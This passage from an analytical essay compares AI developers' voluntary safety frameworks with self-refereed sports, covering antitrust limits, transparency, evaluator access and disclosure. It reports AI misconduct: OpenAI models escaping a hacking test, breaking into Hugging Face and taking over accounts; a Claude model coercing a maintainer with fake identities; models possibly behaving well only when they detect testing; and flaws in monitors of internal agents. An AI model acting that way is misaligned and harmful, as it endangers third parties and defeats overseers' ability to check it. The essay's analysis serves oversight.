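Developers can also choose which rules to accept, which golfers in a tournament can't do. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, and Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed the 2023 commitments, the accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles.

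The rules of sport are also more precise than AI developers' safety frameworks. Ultimate players who disagree about a foul can still agree on the number at which the thrower's count resumes. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say.

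Some of this vagueness is reasonable. Developers have to write rules for models that don't exist yet, so a very precise rule might test for the wrong thing. Ultimate's rule-makers, by contrast, have had more than fifty years of similar disputes to learn from.

Vague rules are especially risky when the person applying them wants a particular answer. In tennis without an umpire, players must settle any doubt about their own calls in the opponent's favor. A framework that only requires a developer to act "as appropriate" leaves the developer to settle the doubt. A better rule might require the company to treat an unclear test result as dangerous until someone with no stake in the release has reviewed it, though this would sometimes delay a safe model.

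The largest difference from sport may be who can change the rules during play. Tennis players can't redraw the lines during a match, but a developer can revise its framework while training a model it covers. Sometimes it should, for instance if researchers discover a new danger. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They add that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company lists its changes and explains them.

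Several frameworks also judge a model's risk partly by comparing it with what competitors have released. This has some logic, since withholding a model does less good if people can already get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But it could let standards fall across the industry, as each company points to the last one that lowered its own. Golf disqualifies players who agree to ignore a rule, but developers could all end up ignoring one without any such agreement.

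California has given these documents some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

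## Are AI developers a small group that will keep meeting?

A loosely worded rule can work among people who know one another and expect to meet again. The friends who played the first games of ultimate needed hardly any enforcement. AI developers are few and compete constantly, so they might seem to have the same advantage.

### How small and how close the group is

Five frontier developers signed the White House accord. In September 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that rivals test one another's models before release. He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. With xAI, that makes eight or nine developers, while the smallest community Ostrom studied had 50 members.

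The number of frontier AI developers probably won't grow much soon, because newcomers start so far behind. In April 2026, David Silver, the former head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, but it had no models or products, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. FutureSearch also thinks AMI Labs, another newcomer, is unlikely to build a frontier model soon.

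Many of the people involved have worked together. Dario Amodei was at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, and Musk was one of OpenAI's founders. The companies compete for the same researchers, and by August 2025 some were offering the best ones pay packages of $100 million, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. A researcher who changes jobs knows how carefully her old employer tested its models, so news of misconduct could spread as it did among whaling captains who gossiped in port. Unlike the captains, though, she may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

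The leaders of these companies know one another but still disagree about the danger. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for safety measures to catch up, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the risk of runaway AI. According to Duball, Huang said after the signing that developers were "moving together as one". But people who disagree about how dangerous a model is will probably also disagree about which breaches are serious.

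The industry's nearest equivalent to a players' association is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit. In mid-2025, its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models and that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish guidelines for managing them. The conditions for joining include no penalty for a member that later stops meeting them.

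The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement among members to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and planned to try sharing with companies outside the group. This cooperation is useful against common dangers, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report that a fellow member has broken its own safety framework.

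The companies have also cooperated against copying that hurt them, which fits the theory of repeated games. *Frontier Model Forum*, an article for businesses that buy AI, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced they were using the Forum to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models by training new ones on the models' answers.

The Chinese developers complicate the claim that the group is small. None of them signed the White House accord, and they are not far behind the leading developers. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7, slightly below the 153.4 of a Google model from seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used a different set of scores and estimated in December that the best Chinese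 open model was only about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

Open models come with downloadable weights, so nobody can recall one after a careless release. An American developer also has few ways to punish a Chinese one for such a release. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but the Associated Press reports that Trump did not want to cooperate much further while the United States was ahead. The lasting communities Ostrom studied knew who belonged and could keep others away from the resource, but an agreement among American developers can't keep outsiders from releasing a dangerous model.

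### What one developer can do to another

The easiest response to a rival's breach is to complain in public. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. According to TechCrunch, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless. xAI published a report the next month. The criticism may have helped, but xAI may have been planning to publish anyway. In ultimate, a foul call stops play until the two sides have dealt with it, whereas xAI kept selling Grok 4 while the report was missing.

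A company can make a stronger complaint if it has tested the rival's model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results at the same time. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) examined two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with its own.

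In one test, researchers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 kept the password secret every time. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and the smaller o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models declined less often but made more things up.

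Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned with their developers' intentions overall as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic also found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and that some of their answers included detailed instructions for making drugs.

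So competitors can publish unwelcome findings about each other and remain on speaking terms. The two companies were also rather generous to each other. OpenAI ranked the Claude models first at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, and Anthropic praised o3. The praise may simply reflect the results, but a company that expects its rival to test it again has a reason to be gentle, like the eBay users who kept quiet for fear of a bad rating in return. When both companies publish at the same time, neither can answer a harsh report with a harsher one until the next exercise.

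The exercise also came too late to affect a release, because all the models were already on the market. Before the results appeared, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested. A rival can learn a good deal about how a finished model behaves, but very little about whether the developer followed its safety framework during training or guards the model's weights. On those two questions, a rival knows less than a fouled player, who felt the contact.

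Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped that such testing would become a "regular practice", and both companies wanted Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to take part, according to the news site iAfrica. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports wider cooperation by September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also plan a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Musk's proposal would improve on the 2025 exercise by running the tests before release. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other measures, such as a duty to fix what the testers find.

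Developers could refuse to deal with an offender, as a team might refuse to play a notorious opponent, but the penalty would be weak. Anthropic did something a little like this in 2025, when it restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for violating Anthropic's terms of service, according to the technology site SQ Magazine. That dispute was about Anthropic's conditions for customers, not about how OpenAI tests its own models. A team can't play if every opponent refuses, but OpenAI lost only the use of a competitor's product and kept its own customers.

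A supplier could do far more damage to a careless developer. Developers need enormous numbers of chips, and most buy them from Nvidia, which signed the accord. But Nvidia would have to give up very large sales to punish a customer, and nothing in the accord calls for that.

### What competition law allows

A sports league can ban a team, but AI companies that agreed to shun a careless competitor might be breaking American antitrust law. O'Keefe (2021) explains in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* that courts usually treat a boycott by competitors as illegal *per se*, meaning they condemn it without weighing the reasons for it. They usually treat an agreement among competitors not to make a certain product the same way.

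Safety has been a poor defence against antitrust claims. A society of engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that very low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that exempting dangerous goods and services from antitrust law would amount to repealing it.

O'Keefe sees a possible way around the problem. Courts have sometimes been more lenient with a profession's code of ethics, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. The code has to come from a professional body, leave prices and output alone, and correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of the work. AI engineers could perhaps adopt a code against building unsafe AI, much as doctors have codes against unscientific treatments. O'Keefe claims only that a court might hear the argument, not that the engineers would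 win. In the medical case he cites, an appeals court allowed the American Medical Association to argue that it had scientific grounds for refusing to work with chiropractors, but the association later lost.

Another important limitation for AI is that his route counts only benefits to customers. Helping customers who can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one could justify the code, but sparing the general public an accident wouldn't.

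Companies have reason to worry about lawsuits. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that includes xAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

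The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense because an agreement to slow down might prevent an accident, but it would also spare the companies the cost of competing, at their customers' expense. Companies can reliably keep an agreement that harms customers, as Green and Porter's cartel did.

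The law on boycotts targets agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to criticise or test a rival takes a much smaller legal risk than one that acts jointly with others. Joint safety standards are also easier to defend than joint penalties. The Supreme Court has recognised that such standards can help competition if experts set them on the merits and companies with something to gain can't bias the process. Developers would therefore probably face less legal risk in agreeing on how to test a model than in agreeing on what to do to a company whose model fails.

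### How many rounds are left

Developers meet often. According to the dates in Epoch AI's list, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and five numbered successors by late April 2026. Anthropic released at least nine Claude models between August 2025 and June 2026, and both companies launched a new model on 5 February 2026. A company that disappoints people with one release soon has to ask for their trust again.

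The lead also changes hands quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. A company that expects to fall behind again within months has a reason to want rules that restrain whoever is in front.

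The incentive changes if a company thinks the rounds are about to end. Many people in the field expect AI systems to become able to train more powerful successors without human help, which they call recursive self-improvement. The first company to reach that point might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up, or it might lose control of its models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that by some estimates it could happen "as soon as next summer". Those fears grew after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, as Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

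A company might cheat without being sure that the end was near. In the original numerical example of a repeated game, honesty was clearly the better strategy, but it stops being so if, in each round, the player sees more than about a one-in-five chance that there won't be another. That calculation leaves the gain from cheating unchanged. A decisive lead in AI would be worth much more than an ordinary violation, so a smaller chance might be enough. Even a developer that doesn't think the end is near may cut corners in self-defence if it suspects a rival of racing for a decisive lead.

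Trump's remarks on the day of the accord encourage this way of thinking. He said the AI race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", according to the Associated Press. He meant the race between the United States and China, not the one between companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the runner-up has so far done well. But a government that believes its country must win has less reason to hold back its fastest company, and Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. Amodei, who had been calling for a slower pace, also spoke of a race, though he wanted to "win safely".

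Some evidence suggests that investors, at least, expect many more rounds of competition. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. That price makes sense only if buyers expect large profits for years, and a company with that much future business has a lot to lose from a scandal. But some of those buyers may be paying for the chance that Anthropic wins outright, which would end the competition.

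A developer also has a selfish reason to be careful in a last round, since losing control of a very powerful model would hurt its own staff and owners along with everyone else. This incentive doesn't depend on rivals, but it is too small, because the company would bear only a fraction of the possible harm and keep most of the gains.

### The people who aren't on the field

Even a small group whose members expected to keep meeting forever would mainly protect its own members. Most of the people an AI accident would hurt are outside the group, and unlike a fouled player, they may not know whose model was involved.

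When an OpenAI model recently broke into Hugging Face's systems, the victim was unusually well placed to complain, because it is an AI company and understood what had happened. If a hospital lost its records in a similar attack, its patients would know much less, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic would have to face them at the next release.

Customers can't be relied on to speak for these outsiders, though defenders of self-policing can point out that customers are able to take their money elsewhere. A customer mostly notices whether the model is useful and safe for her, and her interests can conflict with a stranger's. In the antitrust case, the people suing over an alleged slowdown are customers. A handful of plaintiffs don't represent everyone who pays for a chatbot, but they show that customers can push a company towards more risk for others.

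Employees know far more than customers and can object before any harm occurs. Good researchers also have considerable leverage while rival companies are bidding for them. But employees can't make anyone listen. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach.

Investors can put pressure on a board, and they have reason to fear a disaster that leads to lawsuits. Anthropic warned them in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But they can lose only what they have invested. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage, the owners of a company worth $1.3 trillion would lose everything, and others would still bear most of the harm. Investors also dislike delay. According to Irwin and colleagues, technology shares fell after the November 2026 midterm elections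 on fears that the result would slow data centre construction.

Courts come closest to letting the injured person make the call herself. The plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face breach argue that OpenAI can't use its model's autonomy as an excuse. Eight state attorneys general have sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. These cases can make a developer pay for harm to people outside the industry, which other developers have little reason to demand.

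Lawsuits work best when someone can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. They come after the injury, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it is unclear which laws apply. Damages would also be of little use after an accident that bankrupted the company responsible or disabled the courts.

Outsiders can represent their own interests by voting. Irwin and colleagues conclude from the midterms that American voters "hate unchecked AI", although they accept that the economy and corruption also influenced votes. Voters can demand laws that apply before an accident, which no customer or shareholder can do alone. But they have to wait for an election and then for a legislature to act, while developers release new models every few weeks. People in other countries don't get a vote, though an American model could harm them just as easily.

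## Can anyone see when a developer breaks a rule?

Voters, customers and courts can respond to a developer's breach only if they find out about it. In ultimate, fouls rarely go unnoticed, because the fouled player feels the contact and a dozen others may have seen it. But most of the conduct a safety framework covers happens on a company's own computers, where the only people watching usually work for the company.

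### What outsiders can see

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale. Developers also publish safety reports on most of their major models, and notices about some of the incidents they discover. Much of their other work stays private.

| Part of the work | What outsiders can usually see | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The finished model and what the company writes about it | Methods, computing power, early warning signs |
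| Internal use | Occasional statistics | Which unreleased models the staff use, and for what |
| Testing | Published results, and outsiders' own tests of released models | Results the company leaves out, and most results for unreleased models |
| Security | Incidents that the company or a victim reports | Near misses, and how well the company guards its model weights |

People who see only a developer's public releases can misjudge its progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with one sudden jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. That explanation no longer fit once he included the models Anthropic had not released. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) adds that an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public still thinks an older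 model is the latest.

A developer can also miss its own lapses. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous uses of a model. The gap affected its protection against chemical and biological weapons, and the company hadn't noticed it earlier, according to a security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Self-reporting can't catch a breach that the offender doesn't know about, and in this case nobody outside the company was in a position to notice it, as an opponent in a game would notice contact.

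### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The evaluator METR has seen more of a frontier developer's private work than almost any other outsider. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The data included test scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

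METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic crosses a threshold if a year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old pace and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers in one model before the next arrives.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and easily graded results. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many tests, they estimated 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

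Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of what might slow the research down, and forecasts for future models. METR still controlled its methods and conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

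That right matters because it lets readers know that something is missing. METR had weaker terms for an earlier review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company used such a veto, outsiders might never learn that a review had happened.

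METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

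This access may have been most useful for comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, which nobody else outside the company could easily do. In August, the public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

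Using figures in the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR calculated that one indicator implied progress at 1.97 times the old pace. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

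So the public statement was probably true, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had. A tennis player with that much doubt would have to give the point to her opponent. Anthropic resolved the doubt in its own favour in public, but recorded the doubt in a document it knew an evaluator would read.

### Did Anthropic call its own penalty?

Three months later Anthropic went further in the prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company revised one paragraph of it. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,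 not on what it had observed in current ones.

The declaration resembles a golfer's self-called penalty in that no outsider could have forced it. Anthropic also made it before the evidence was conclusive. Its policy counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. That is sensible because by the time test scores prove that research has sped up, the faster research has already happened. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line already. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment.

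The comparison fails when it comes to penalties. A golfer who accidentally moves her ball can look up the penalty, but no rule book sets one for crossing the threshold. Crossing it is a sign that the company should take more precautions, not a breach. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and do more security research. It also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. When Anthropic made the declaration, it was still "evaluating the implications".

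Anthropic also wrote the threshold and had recently changed it. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for the automation of research among the changes since the previous report. The new threshold may be better, but golfers who apply the rule on moved balls to themselves don't rewrite it between tournaments.

The circumstances make it hard to tell how voluntary the declaration was. Companies that hide serious risks from people buying their shares can end up in court, and METR had published its assessment five days earlier. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its safety policy page. Brian Davis, the golfer who reported touching a reed, also had reason to think others might find out, but video could confirm the contact once he reported it. Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its declaration,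 or said which future models it means and when it expects them.

### How the Hugging Face breach came out

The breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, became public because the victim noticed it. In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but could not tell whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face was in a similar position to a player who feels a foul but doesn't see who hit her.

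OpenAI disclosed the following week, on 21 July, that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the company was still investigating two days later. Fortune (2026) reports that executives at other AI firms pressed OpenAI for details, and that it promised a technical report without giving a date.

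The report, published on 26 August, revealed that OpenAI had missed several chances to intervene. Around the end of May, an internal team saw AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

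OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this. It also acknowledged that its training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the breach, something no victim could have discovered. Two independent research firms published reports on the same day, but OpenAI still had not disclosed everything (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

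In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over some Hugging Face user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. The public heard about that episode roughly four months after it happened, and probably only because a more serious attack had led people to look.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models within weeks of the July breach. The publicity may have prompted them to check their records, or a competitor's admission may have made it easier to make their own. Either way, one visible incident led to the disclosure of others that outsiders had not seen.

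### Employees and the teammate who admits the foul

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The article appeared on 29 September, the day OpenAI's president signed the White House accord.

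The closest counterpart in sport to a developer's employees is the ultimate player who tells the other team that her own side has made a bad call. Like her, employees can see conduct that opponents can't, such as which tests the company skipped and how its managers responded to an alarm.

An ultimate player, though, can speak to both teams, and the rules require her to. The two OpenAI employees complained to their own bosses, who had a release date to meet. Outsiders heard about it only because people not authorised to speak publicly talked to reporters, long after it was too late to prevent the breach. The episode somewhat resembles the 2013 semifinal in which, as one player remembers it, a coach shouted at his hesitating captain to call a foul.

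In April 2023, OpenAI executives told employees at a staff meeting that an intruder had got into the company's systems that year. They did not tell the public, reportedly because the intruder had not reached customers' information. Although employees knew about the breach, the public did not learn of it until over a year later, when The New York Times reported it, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*.

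Still, whistleblowers are an unreliable way to enforce a rule. Each sees only part of the company, and one who speaks publicly risks her job and her friendships there. Some whistleblowers will also be wrong. A large company receives many internal warnings, and journalists write about the ones that a disaster made famous. The OpenAI case therefore doesn't show how often such warnings are right. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and that it acts promptly when people report problems.

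A leak can still make it riskier to ignore the next warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, expects the story to be "Exhibit One" if anyone sues OpenAI over its agents. An executive who knows that an email may be read out in court has a reason to answer it more carefully, but also a reason to discourage people from writing such emails.

### When the tester reports the misconduct

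The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an account of misconduct it had observed firsthand. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute had reasons to keep quiet, because the model had reached a real person during a test the institute itself ran with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. It still published its findings in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic published a separate assessment that called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". If either organisation had left out something important, the other could have contradicted it, so both accounts are easier to believe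 than one company's report about itself.

The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked no less often. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. A developer that relied on its model's answers to moral questions would therefore have missed the problem.

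This is the best of the three cases for an outsider, because a public body watched the model's conduct and could describe it. But the test could not reveal whether Anthropic had followed its own framework when it trained the model or decided to release it. A model can behave badly even if its developer kept every promise, and it can turn out to be harmless even if the developer skipped a promised test.

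### Why honest companies also struggle to see

Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute ran the scenario on them, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or better at noticing when they are being watched. The results fit either explanation, just as a footballer who fouls only when the referee looks away would have the same record as one who has stopped fouling.

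Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August risk report, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". The problem affects the company as much as anyone checking on it. Every test result it publishes could be accurate and still poorly predict how the model will behave for customers.

Many tests have also become too easy. Once the best models get nearly everything right, scores can't show whether the next model is slightly or vastly more capable. The blogger who wrote about the August report noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached this point. Companies then rely on weaker evidence. METR (2026) objected in a May review that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had drawn on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and METR thought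 the survey's sample size, wording and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

Asking the people who do the work has not become much more reliable since. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their jobs. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and itself estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of two. Both figures can be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the computers to finish it. But the answer can change a lot depending on whether the question is about employees' speed or the company's progress.

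Even good measurements can be analysed in different ways. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from analysing the same test scores under different assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If Anthropic made unusually slow progress before late 2025, its later progress would look faster by comparison. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. A company could choose either a defensible method that puts it below the threshold or one that puts it above, without inventing any data.

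The developer makes that choice about itself, often when much depends on the answer, so honest bias is as much a risk here as on the field. An outsider who learns only the final answer can't tell whether it came from careful judgement or wishful thinking.

Monitoring inside the company has weaknesses too. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. If a model can evade the monitor, its developer may sincerely but wrongly report that nothing happened.

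### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to withhold information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power.

The first reason is strong for technical details. A full description of how a model got out of its test environment could help someone repeat the attack, and a precise account of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief. The reason is much weaker for simple facts about conduct. Telling the public that OpenAI's staff had investigated an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue would not show anyone how to break into a system. Many details also become less dangerous once a company has fixed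 the weakness, so the company can justify a delay more easily than permanent silence.

Trade secrets are also a real concern, since a company that spends billions on research can't be expected to give the results to its competitors. But the company decides what to publish, and it bears the loss from publishing while others bear part of the loss from secrecy. It can also call almost anything a trade secret. Anthropic attributed a sudden jump in one model's abilities to human researchers. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it called its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic may have been right about the cause, but readers had to take its word for what the interviews showed.

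Anthropic defended the METR redactions on both safety and commercial grounds. It said they removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If a faster race is dangerous, publishing details that speed up research would make everyone less safe.

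The argument is plausible for methods. It is weaker for a forecast of how fast Anthropic expects to improve, because a rival that reads the number still has to work out how to match it. Rivals might invest more in automated research after seeing the number, but Anthropic had already announced publicly that it expected to cross the threshold. The argument also doesn't explain why the company would drop METR's check on how it divides its computing power, since it could have let METR do the check and then redacted the result.

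The redactions are hard to judge because Anthropic would want them whether its motive was public safety or profit. McCandlish offered both motives, and both may be sincere. An outsider can learn more from cases where the two conflict, such as a disclosure that would help the public and embarrass the company without giving its rivals anything. Anthropic passed such a test when it disclosed the gap in its classifier. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, but added that his praise assumed it was not leaving out the worst.

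Evaluators' reports don't always need heavy redactions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR exercise on the risk of AI agents inside the companies escaping control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, none of the four withheld anything important to the report's conclusions. The exercise focused more on dangers than on the speed of research, so the companies may have had fewer valuable secrets to protect.

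Each of these reasons supports keeping some information from the public or from competitors, but none supports keeping it from everyone outside the company. Anthropic implicitly accepted this when it let METR read the private report. Auditors have ways to check confidential information without disclosing it. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the unredacted assessment, so that elected officials could read the evidence that METR saw but could not share.

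## Do developers keep their rules when it costs them?

Admitting to a faulty filter is embarrassing, but it doesn't stop a company from selling anything. Other safety promises are much more expensive to keep, because a developer may have to stop training a model, or leave a finished one unsold, while its rivals carry on. Of the five conditions from sport, the two that matter most here are low stakes, which make a rule easy to keep, and a strong shared culture, which can lead people to keep a rule even when the stakes are high.

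### What a delay could cost

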